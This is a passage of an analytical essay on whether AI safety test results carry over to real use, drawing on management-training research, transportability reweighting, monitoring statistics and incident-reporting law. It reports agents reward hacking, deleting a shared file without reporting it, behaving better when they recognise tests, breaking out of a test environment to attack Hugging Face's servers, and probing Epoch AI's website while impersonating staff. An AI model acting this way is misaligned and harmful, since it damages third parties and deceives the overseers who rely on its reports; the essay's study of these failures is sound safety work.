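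The document seems to have worked differently from the safety lead. It made agents more cautious in their own modules but did not make them check more. In the news task, combining the document with the safety lead fell short for one model, and the link between checking and safety was clear only for Opus 4.7. The study also included ten consulting assignments, some of them ethically dubious. There, the gap between single agents and teams was clearest with the oldest model, Opus 4.1, and adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command more than closed it. All the models were Anthropic's. The comparison also treats the single agent's choice as the right one, which is easier to accept for missed sepsis than for every trade-off between safety and cost.

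### An agent for every user

Srinivasan's agents had a common task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead studied agents that each worked for a different person but shared a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They built 77 scenarios across four such settings and compared teams of these agents against a single coordinating agent that served everyone. On average, the teams did worse in all four settings.

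In the computing-budget task, up to 16 researchers had jobs of varying importance, and the budget could not cover them all. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Many agents did nothing, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size, which fits the idea that nobody had taken responsibility for setting priorities.

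Having a lead helped little in another setting, where personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip. One user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but it arrived before the order was placed in only 47–67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran cases that had failed. With Opus 5, the request was honoured in 46% of plain reruns, 47% of reruns where only a lead could place the order, and 73% of reruns where the agent could not order until it had read its messages.

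At the clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar, and many offered a later date or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine patient. Here, instructions were enough to raise the success rate for Opus 5 from 71% to 95%. The researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment and to act on information from other callers. The coordinator had succeeded 84% of the time without these instructions, so the result does not show that a team does better than a coordinator when both have them.

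Most of these failures concern how well agents served a group, and only some involve safety. They also suggest that safety training shouldn't be blamed for everything that goes wrong in a team. An assistant that places an order before reading a message about someone's medication may have learned to be considerate well enough. In that case, more training in consideration would help little, and changing the ordering system would help more.

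## Which conditions of transfer do people and AI models share?

A manager returning from laboratory training and a newly released AI model have both left the setting in which they were last measured. Experimenters face the same problem when they want to use a result elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a researcher may apply an experimental result to a new population, a property they call transportability. They complain that most earlier writing listed "threats", or things that might go wrong. In their view, researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because naming a threat looks prudent, while stating the assumption that would make an inference valid invites criticism.

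### From Los Angeles to New York

In Pearl and Bareinboim's first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of a given age in the same way in both cities, the researchers can weight each age group's effect in the trial by that group's share of New York's population. Demographers have made such corrections for about a century.

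In a safety test, the model takes the place of the treatment, and kinds of context take the place of age groups:

rate in use = sum over all contexts of (rate in that context × share of that context in use)

For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of chats and 4% of agent tasks, and that 90% of the test consists of chats. The test result is:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.49%

If only 40% of actual use consists of chats, the rate in use is:

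0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 4% = 2.44%

The model misbehaves five times as often in use as in the test, although it behaves the same way in each context. A tester who knows how often each context comes up in use can correct for this by reweighting the test results, which *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) calls recalibration. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing benchmark scores reweighted in this way for a few typical environments.

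Now suppose that outside tests the model really misbehaves in 8% of agent tasks. The rate in use is then:

0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 8% = 4.84%

Reweighting the test still gives 2.44%, and further analysis of the same results will not reveal the mistake. Finding it requires measuring the model's behaviour in agent tasks outside the test. The mix of contexts accounts for a factor of five in the total error, and the change in behaviour for another factor of two. Williams and colleagues divided their forecast errors at OpenAI in much the same way and found that most of the largest came from the artificial environment rather than from changes in what people asked.

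### What counts as the same context?

Pearl and Bareinboim's second example shows why researchers shouldn't assume that two populations have equal rates within a context. In it, the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Age determines the response to treatment, and a New Yorker may be much older or younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same level of skill, so weighting by language skill could give the wrong answer.

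"Agent task" may be a label of this sort. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of short tasks and 10% of long ones. If three-quarters of the agent tasks are short in testing but three-quarters are long in use, the overall rate rises from 4% to 8%. The increase comes from the mix of tasks rather than a change in the model's behaviour, and a tester who had recorded the length of each task could have corrected for it.

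Finer categories cannot solve every problem, because they can only sort behaviour that was observed in tests. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises every test, the results contain no examples of how it behaves otherwise. They also contain no examples from contexts the testers left out. The formula needs a rate for every context that occurs in use, and single-agent tests do not supply one for teams. Stranger groups had a similar gap, because they included no bosses and so gave no evidence of how a manager would behave in front of his own boss.

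The share of each kind of task is uncertain too. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that past conversations alone cannot identify the process that will produce future ones, because what users write depends partly on the model's replies and on the product around it. People will probably give a more reliable agent longer and riskier tasks, so improving the model can itself change these shares.

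Pearl and Bareinboim's solution is to draw a diagram of causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. They assume that any unmarked mechanism works the same way in both. An algorithm can then determine from the diagram whether a result can carry over and how to adjust it. Researchers still need knowledge of the subject to decide which mechanisms to mark, because no result can carry over if they mark them all.

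### Which explanations concern the mix?

Several explanations from the research on models mainly concern the mix of contexts. Difficult prompts are rare in everyday use, safety training for a long time consisted mostly of chats, and a new model may attract new kinds of requests. The laboratory's mix was also unusual, because a manager there spent most of the day discussing relationships, a subject that might take up ten minutes of his day at work.

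Recognising a test, copying a teammate and responding to an unsupportive boss all concern behaviour within a context. For example, a manager may speak frankly in a budget meeting with one boss but not in the same kind of meeting with another.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write behaviour as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding (the instructions, memory, tools and interface around the model), and C is the context, including the users and whoever supervises the system. This is Lewin's B = f(P, E) with the model in place of the person and the environment split into S and C. They imagine two medical services that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask about allergies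 and current medication before answering, a difference that a test of the model alone cannot detect.

In an experiment with three models and 180 transcripts, instructions to help users check the answers raised one model to the top score for doing so and had no measurable effect on another. A tester therefore cannot assume that a set of instructions will have the same effect on one model as on another.

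Other failures, such as OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o, happen because testers measure the wrong outcome. The formula applies only if testers measure the same outcome in the controlled setting and the real one.

### How often do laboratory findings hold up?

Despite all these ways for a result to fail, laboratory findings in psychology usually point in the same direction as field findings. Gregory Mitchell compared 217 pairs of laboratory and field findings from 82 meta-analyses, extending a 1999 comparison of 38 topics. Fradera (2012), in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?*, reports that effect sizes in the two settings correlated at about 0.7. In occupational psychology, the area closest to management training, the correlation was 0.89, and only 2 of 71 effects ran in the opposite direction outside the laboratory. In social psychology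 the correlation was 0.53. Across all areas, 14% of the effects reversed. Small effects reverse more easily than large ones, and social psychologists had reported more of them.

A high correlation means that effects that are larger in the laboratory also tend to be larger in the field, though their sizes may differ between the two settings. *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science*, which compares 203 pairs of findings about work, reports an average effect (also expressed as a correlation) of 0.25 in the laboratory and 0.14 in the field. The laboratory and field rankings of effects by size correlated at 0.61, noticeably less than Mitchell's figure for occupational psychology.

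There is much less evidence on teams. In *That Laboratory-Derived Findings Generalize to Work Teams*, Morgan (2013) examined 348 articles from 25 years of five leading journals. Only two included data from both a laboratory and a workplace, and one of those compared what students said they would do with what employees did. Of six meta-analyses that compared the two settings, three found stronger relationships in the field, one found them in the laboratory, and two found no difference.

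In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell offers an explanation for the differences between fields. Occupational psychologists try to reproduce the workplace in the laboratory, which he calls mundane realism. Social psychologists more often aim for psychological realism, using different events to produce the feelings people would have outside the laboratory. T-groups relied almost entirely on psychological realism, since the conflicts and anxieties were genuine but the room looked nothing like an office. Replaying real conversations is an extreme case of mundane realism, and on Mitchell's account it should predict an AI model's behaviour in use better than an invented blackmail scenario.

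Mitchell's figures don't measure how often AI safety tests hold up. They describe relationships between variables, averaged over many studies, and researchers may mostly field-test findings they already trust. There is far less data on models. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on OpenAI's difficult prompts for eight kinds of harmful content, but two of those kinds became clearly more common in use. That proportion is higher than Mitchell's 14%, but eight cases are too few to make much of it. Even within occupational psychology, studies of performance evaluations carried over less well than others, according to the BPS, Britain's psychological society. Mitchell advises judging transfer "finding by finding, setting by setting".

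### Bystanders, cyclists and apes

Researchers have often borrowed ideas about people to explain particular failures of AI models. Vaid based his predictions about cheating on studies of descriptive norms, which found that people tend to do what they see others in their group doing. Srinivasan and colleagues drew on experiments with bystanders in emergencies and on research into the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) proposes a "Synthetic Hawthorne Effect", named after people's tendency to change their behaviour when observed. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares a model that hides its misbehaviour to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while hiding his drug use.

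Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, come closer to the comparison with training. A personality questionnaire is valid only if people who score as extraverted also behave that way. They argue that asking a model what it would do in an imaginary situation requires similar evidence that its answers match its behaviour, because a questionnaire offers a short description and a few answers, while an agent gets messy information from many sources and can act on it. They find the same weakness in safety training that teaches a model to give good answers and assumes that good actions will follow. But none of the work mentioned here compares models with employees returning from a course.

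The most pointed objection to such comparisons comes from Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on scheming models with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", she seemed to have invented a compound word. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. Nim's famous sentence of 16 signs was a string of repeated requests for an orange. The early researchers had relied on anecdotes, used few controls and seldom asked what a more ordinary explanation would predict. Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in some work on scheming.

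Measurements designed for people can mislead when applied to AI models. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) notes that reversing the order of questions can substantially change a model's answers, though it hardly matters to a person. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), despite its title, disclaims any analogy with human awareness. The study altered how far three open models treated a situation as a test, and the effects differed from model to model.

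These are good reasons for caution about words like "norm" and "responsibility", which have human connotations, but they do not rule out comparing conditions. A researcher can change one condition and measure what happens, in people or in models, without deciding whether a model experiences anything. Srinivasan and colleagues, for example, define diffusion of responsibility by behaviour, as an agent's failure in a team to prevent a harm that it would prevent when working alone.

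### Seven conditions compared

The table gives one piece of evidence from each side for each condition.

| Condition | Trainees | AI models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of tasks | Practice on rectangles helped less with other shapes | Safety training in chats left gaps in agent work | Shared |
| Norms of the receiving group | Change faded more among people trained with strangers | One accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% | Similar effect, perhaps a different cause |
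| Rewards there | New managers did better in restaurants that encouraged what they had learned | Approval can affect a model in use, but its weights do not learn from it | Partly shared |
| Knowing one is observed | Students worked harder while somebody watched | Covert actions became rarer when edited reasoning assumed a test | Shared, but less predictable in models |
| Persistence over time | Most of the insurance agents' gain had gone after eight weeks | Behaviour can drift during a task, but a fresh start removes most of the drift | Mostly different |
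| Individual or group as the unit | Training top teams did not improve their organisations | Teams missed more sepsis cases than single agents | Shared |
| Who measures | Participants often chose their own raters | Developers often control both the data and the grader | Shared, as a source of error |

Task similarity is the best-supported condition for both people and AI models, but surface similarity is not always what matters. Judd's children coped with a new depth of water because they understood refraction, and Anthropic's model learned to resist using blackmail after training on written advice that looked nothing like the test. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also found, in small artificial models, that training on the reason for a behaviour helped the behaviour transfer.

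It is less certain whether people and agents share norms as a condition of transfer, because agents may copy an accepted cheat either as permitted or simply as a method that works. Vaid searched inside an open model for a pattern associated with being told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where working alone scored 0 and explicit permission scored 1, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, compared with 0.35 for those that saw the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that agents treated the accepted cheat as permitted. In another experiment, 53 of 84 agents cheated when the cheating agent recommended its method in the team chat, and 54 of 84 cheated without the recommendation. If peer approval worked on agents as it does on people, the recommendation should have had some effect. The agents seem to have been influenced more by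 what the system accepted than by another agent's approval.

A manager can learn from rewards at work to abandon a new habit, as Georgenson expected Susan to abandon her new appraisal method. A model cannot learn from rewards in this way unless somebody trains it again, but it may already have expectations about rewards from earlier training, as o3 did when it sided with its grader.

Observation affects models less predictably than it affects people. A student can see whether the experimenter is in the room, but a model has to infer from what it reads whether somebody is testing it and why.

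In both groups of people and groups of agents, behaviour that seemed good in an individual did not produce a good result for the whole. But agents that ignore a problem outside their part of a project may be following instructions sensibly, and Srinivasan and colleagues note that an agent that takes initiative beyond its assignment can also cause harm. A team designer therefore has to decide what each agent may act on, much as a company does for its employees.

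The table also includes who measures behaviour, because this affects what we know about the behaviour more than the behaviour itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence often relies on private conversations that only the developer can see. The graders in Williams and colleagues' study were versions of GPT-5, from the same family as the models they graded. A friend who rates a manager may be too kind, while a related model may miss the same things as the model it grades. Outsiders are at a disadvantage too, because they seldom see a model's full reasoning. In the tests on public conversations, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

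### A model cannot unlearn by Friday

A released model's weights usually stay fixed, so anything it picks up in use must be in the text it is processing or in notes that software saves and gives back to it. This is mostly an advantage. In Vaid's experiments, for example, new agents picked up little of the earlier agents' cheating habit. But without saved notes, a model cannot gradually improve by working in a good workplace, so it could not make the delayed gains that Hand and colleagues found in managers.

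The greater risk to a model's good behaviour is further training. *Shared SFT Lessons* reports that harmless training on examples could preserve a model's abilities but erase a behaviour that earlier training had installed. A developer who updates a model to improve its coding may therefore need to repeat the safety tests, even if the update had nothing to do with safety. Memory will make models more like managers, because an agent that keeps notes for months can pick up both good and bad habits.

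### Running Monday morning again

Researchers can put an AI model through the same situation many times while changing the conditions. The UK institute, for example, replayed one attack repeatedly while changing what Mythos 5 knew about its target. Researchers could not repeat a manager's meeting in this way, with his boss friendly in some runs and hostile in others, so the field studies of managers could only suggest causes that experiments on models can identify. Repeated runs also make fairly rare behaviour measurable. If a model misbehaves on average once in 1,000 runs of a scenario, 3,000 runs have about a 95% chance of including at least one case.

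Running one scenario 3,000 times gives information only about that scenario, much as Bowers's thousands of respondents could describe only 23 organisations. A safety test that runs each of ten scenarios thousands of times will give precise figures for those ten, but the main uncertainty may be whether they resemble anything that happens when the model is in use.

### A thousand copies

If 1,000 managers each have an independent 2% chance of picking up a bad habit in training, about 20 of them will have it, and their colleagues will probably notice the difference. If a model has a 2% chance of having acquired a similar fault in training, 1,000 copies of it will most likely all be free of the fault, but there is a 2% chance that every copy has it. The expected number affected is 20 in both cases, but if the model has the fault, there are no unaffected copies to provide a contrast or catch the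 mistakes.

The copies may not all misbehave at once, because a fault may appear only in certain situations and models' outputs vary from run to run. Even so, eight copies reviewing one another's work do not provide eight independent opinions. But a developer who finds the fault can correct it in every copy, whereas a trainer would have to persuade the 20 managers one at a time.

### Chosen because they passed

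AI developers may reject a model that does badly in safety tests, or adjust it and test it again, whereas trainers did not use last-day scores to decide which managers could go home. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that if an evaluation does not reliably measure honesty, training a model to do well on it may not make the model honest.

Pearl and Bareinboim give a medical example of the problem. Once doctors find that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug makers look for ways to lower cholesterol. Researchers then have to reassess how a treatment affects heart disease, because the conditions under which they established its effect have changed. Similarly, a safety score may predict a model's behaviour well until developers start training models to improve the score.

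Selecting the version of a model with the best score can make that score misleading even without such training. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model, all of which misbehave 1% of the time, and tries each on 1,000 different prompts. By chance, the best version will typically misbehave about five times, for a score of 0.5%. If the developer releases that version, it will misbehave about twice as often in use as it did in the test, even though it did not recognise the test and its behaviour did not change. Testing it on new prompts would give a figure of about 1%, provided the developer did not use those results to choose again.

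## What has been done to close the gap, and did it work?

Testing a chosen model on new prompts corrects a score that was high by luck, but it does not help with a boss who ignores what a course taught or with tasks that nobody tested. Companies have tried for decades to make training last at work, and researchers have measured some of the results. The remedies for AI are newer, and for most of them the public record consists of stated intentions and a few cases.

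### Training the whole team

Team building succeeded the family group. An actual work team meets, usually with an outside adviser, to set goals, settle who does what, solve problems or improve relationships. *Does Team Building Work?* (Klein, DiazGranados and colleagues, 2009) pooled 60 correlations between team building and its results, and found an average of 0.31 after correcting for measurement error. Team building correlated more strongly with members' feelings about the team and how they worked together (0.44 for both) than with the team's performance (0.26). Programmes focused on goals (0.37) or roles (0.35) did somewhat better than those focused on relationships (0.26), the T-group's main subject.

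Team members usually report their own trust in each other, knowing they have just been through a programme meant to increase it. Performance figures can have the same weakness when they rely on people's ratings. The earlier meta-analysis by Salas, Rozell, Mullen and Driskell (1999), which Klein and colleagues set out to update, found no significant effect on performance overall. People's ratings of performance rose slightly, while objective measures tended, if anything, to fall. Klein and colleagues' analysis is larger and more favourable, but a company that wants to know whether team building raised output should still measure output directly.

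McEwan and colleagues (2017) provide better-controlled evidence. They pooled controlled experiments on 72 teamwork programmes with 8,439 participants and found medium-sized effects on teamwork and team performance. Raters may still have known which teams took part in the programmes.

Improving a team does not necessarily improve the organisation. Robertson, Roberts and Porras (1993), in *Dynamics of Planned Organizational Change*, pooled 52 evaluations of planned change in working organisations. Programmes aimed at social factors, including team building, had an average effect of 0.24 on individuals' behaviour but only 0.12 on organisational outcomes such as productivity, absenteeism and job satisfaction (again expressed as correlations). The two figures come from partly different studies, so they do not show that exactly half the effect was lost. In the ten studies that measured both, larger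 changes in behaviour went with larger changes in outcomes, with a correlation of 0.53. This gives some support to programmes that try to change behaviour, but the 66 outcome measures from those ten studies are not independent, and Robertson and colleagues included only published work, which probably favours successes.

### Showing the behaviour and training the boss

T-group trainers seldom specified what a manager should do differently. In behaviour modelling training, the trainer describes the desired behaviour, shows someone doing it, lets trainees practise and gives them feedback. The trainer is also supposed to take steps to get trainees to use the behaviour at work.

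QIC-WD's *Behavior Modeling Training* summarises a 2005 meta-analysis by Taylor, Russ-Eft and Chan, which found that the training had large effects on knowledge and skills but only modest effects on behaviour at work. Much of the gap therefore remained, even with a method designed with transfer in mind. Transfer was better when trainees set goals for using the skills, when they were appraised partly on whether they used them, and when their supervisors took the same training. Training supervisors directly addresses Susan's problem with her manager.

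Some changes to the course helped too. Trainees who saw both good and bad examples found the rules harder to learn but used the skills more at work, like the batters who practised against mixed pitches. Trainees who already knew the job did better with practice scenarios they had made up themselves. However, these findings mostly come from comparing one set of studies with another. A company that also sends supervisors on the course, for example, probably takes the subject more seriously, which might account for some of the difference.

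The measured benefit also depends on who rates it. In a later meta-analysis of 107 evaluations of management training, Taylor, Russ-Eft and Taylor (2009) found the largest effects when trainees rated themselves and somewhat smaller ones when their superiors rated them. Ratings by colleagues, and especially by subordinates, showed much less change. The pattern held within 14 studies that used all four kinds of rater, so differences between courses cannot explain it. Subordinates may miss some of what a manager does, but they are among the best placed to judge whether a course on how to treat subordinates has worked.

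### Six offices after a workshop

*The Neglected Half of Training* (Michalak, 1981) followed six offices of a large manufacturing company whose supervisors and managers had all attended a workshop on interpersonal skills. The workshop already contained much of what the research recommends. Top managers came to say what they expected, the content dealt with real problems, and participants made specific plans for using the skills. Supervisors and employees answered a questionnaire about their office before the workshop and again one month and six months after it. Managers received the early results, much as in survey feedback, and designed their own follow-up.

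Three offices improved. Their managers met regularly with staff about the problems the workshop had identified and made changes as a result, such as cutting unnecessary typing. One manager began to enforce lunch and quitting times strictly. Even in that office the gains lasted, apparently because employees took the strictness as a sign that the boss was finally interested.

In the other three offices, follow-up was poor or absent. One manager held a lunch to discuss the problems and then got too busy. Scores in that office had risen in many areas after a month, but by six months they were back where they started. The manager of the lowest-scoring office declined to do anything, saying "Let sleeping dogs lie." In the two lowest offices, people thought worse of their workplace after six months than before the training. Michalak suspects that the workshop had raised expectations that nobody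 met.

All six offices had the same goal-setting exercise, so goals set on the course were not enough by themselves. It is less clear that follow-up made the difference, because the managers chose how much to do, and an interested manager might have improved an office without any workshop. Less typing could also make people happier with their office whether or not their supervisor had learned to listen. The study recorded what people thought of their workplace but did not separately check how supervisors behaved.

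### Releasing a model to a few people first

AI developers have tried to improve their tests by replaying real conversations and making simulated workplaces more realistic. Researchers have also changed the setting, for instance by appointing a safety lead in a team of agents. Other remedies extend observation into real use, since tests will miss things.

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to its own staff or a small share of users, looks for problems, and then widens access. An early example was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four sizes during 2019, starting with the smallest. At the end, the company reported no strong evidence of misuse. That might mean the caution worked, the model was never very dangerous, or nobody noticed the misuse.

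A staged release can reveal failures that tests miss because the first users bring their own files, habits and misunderstandings. OpenAI found some of these failures through limited internal use of a long-running model, which is one of the few documented successes. But the staff of an AI company know how to phrase a request and when to distrust an answer, so they are a poor sample of the public. The developer also has to measure the right thing, which OpenAI did not do in its small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

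### Looking for one case in ten million

After release, a developer can go on checking conversations, usually with another model as the monitor. Random samples have the same trouble with rare harms as deployment simulation. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a sample of 1 million contains even one case is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the developer would need to sample about 30 million to have a 95% chance of including one. Checking every conversation avoids the sampling problem but can produce far more false alarms than real cases. Suppose a service has a billion conversations a day, and its monitor catches 98% of the failures but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. Reviewers would then receive 98 real cases a day among about a million false alarms.

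The 98% figure is realistic for some kinds of misbehaviour. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which a model caught about 98% of the reward hacking in agents' logs, though it missed subtle cases. The detection rate for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, was 71% to 81%, and all of those cases were artificial. There were about three false alarms for every two real catches. That ratio would be much worse in ordinary use, where misbehaviour is rarer than in logs collected to test auditors.

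A monitor's misses also affect statistics. AISI used a monitor to count cheating in its evaluations, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some instances. This holds only if false alarms don't outnumber misses, so the institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms.

Monitoring conversations misses some harm, such as when a patient misremembers good medical advice. Developers also cannot monitor a model whose weights other people have downloaded and run on their own machines. When monitoring does find something, outsiders may not hear of it for a long time. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known for many months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki as a message board.

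### A public scoreboard

Independent testing addresses another weakness, that developers evaluate their own models. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios across 11 environments. Testers repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

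Differences this large, measured in the same way by an outsider, are useful to anyone choosing between models. The tracker could also expose one kind of gap, where a model does well on its developer's tests but badly on Gray Swan's. But the tracker is also a set of tests. Keeping the items secret stops a model from learning the answers in training, but the model may still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test, which is a particular concern with GPT-6.2 Astra. The score is also an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the rest would score 4%, which could falsely reassure a customer whose business often involves that scenario.

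Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that small-scale cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. This is plausible, and a good reason to be wary of the models at the bottom of the tracker. But a model that behaves well when working on a build cache won't necessarily behave well when dealing with a patient or a bank account. Nobody has yet published a comparison of tracker scores with rates of cheating in use.

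Gray Swan runs public contests with prizes for people who find ways round a model's safeguards. In the November contest, between 0.3% and 11.4% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Thousands of contestants will think of attacks that a small team of testers would not, so the contests come closer to covering the range of real misuse, but they don't measure how often ordinary users run into problems.

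### What a developer has to report

Incident-reporting laws are meant to reveal failures in use to people outside the company. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench bad policies if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing more evidence.

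Under the law, developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the report gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The definition is narrow. For example, it covers loss of control that causes death or injury, but it covers a model's use of deception against its developer's controls only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly bill analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

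In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, for the news site Mission Local, that a state official told a hearing the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California's AI safety law. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

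So the law missed the kind of event regulators could have learned most from, a serious failure that happened to kill nobody. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. That fits the Hugging Face attack well but would leave out an agent that deleted its own user's files.

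Even a wider definition would not let outsiders compare a model's safety test results with its behaviour in use. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, from January 2027 the state must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. Outsiders cannot look up a model's test results without its name, and they also need the number of conversations to judge whether ten incidents reflect a dangerous model or just heavy use.

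AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California law with those of New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours. A shorter deadline makes developers report sooner but does not necessarily make them report more, and there are no results to judge yet. Publication duties also depend on enforcement. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to.

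### Who takes the risk?

Every remedy that relies on real use has the same cost, which is that somebody may get hurt before the developer knows of the failure. The expected number of people harmed is roughly:

harm per conversation × conversations per day × days until the developer stops it

If one conversation in a million harms someone and the developer needs ten days to notice and respond, a full release with a billion conversations a day harms about 10,000 people. A release to 1% of users harms about 100. But this assumes the developer takes equally long to notice in both cases. If the developer notices only after 100 complaints, that takes ten days with the small release and less than three hours with the full one, and about 100 people are harmed either way. A staged release therefore protects people mainly when harm takes time to show or the developer takes time to act.

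OpenAI has long defended learning from real use. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it argued that laboratory research and testing cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model, so gradual release is a necessary part of making models safe. The evidence on evaluations supports the claim about the limits of testing, but it is less useful for determining how much harm is acceptable during gradual release, or who should decide.

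Critics object most strongly when the risk falls on people who have nothing to do with the model. In *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, Ward (2026) rejects letting a model commit offences to find out how far it will go, and notes that this summer's incidents reached companies that had never agreed to take part. Ward adds that a person could switch off each of the safeguards. The problem continued in October, when agents in a safety evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Epoch AI reports in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* that the agents got no private data.

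Ward's objection is hard to answer for tests of hacking, where testers can block the model's access to outside systems. Blocking access makes the test a poorer guide to what the model would do on the open internet, but that drawback at least falls on people who chose to run the test. OpenAI's argument is stronger for failures that are common, mild and easy to reverse, such as needless requests for confirmation, because they can be discovered after annoying only a few users. If a failure could kill many people at once, the first report would come too late to help them.
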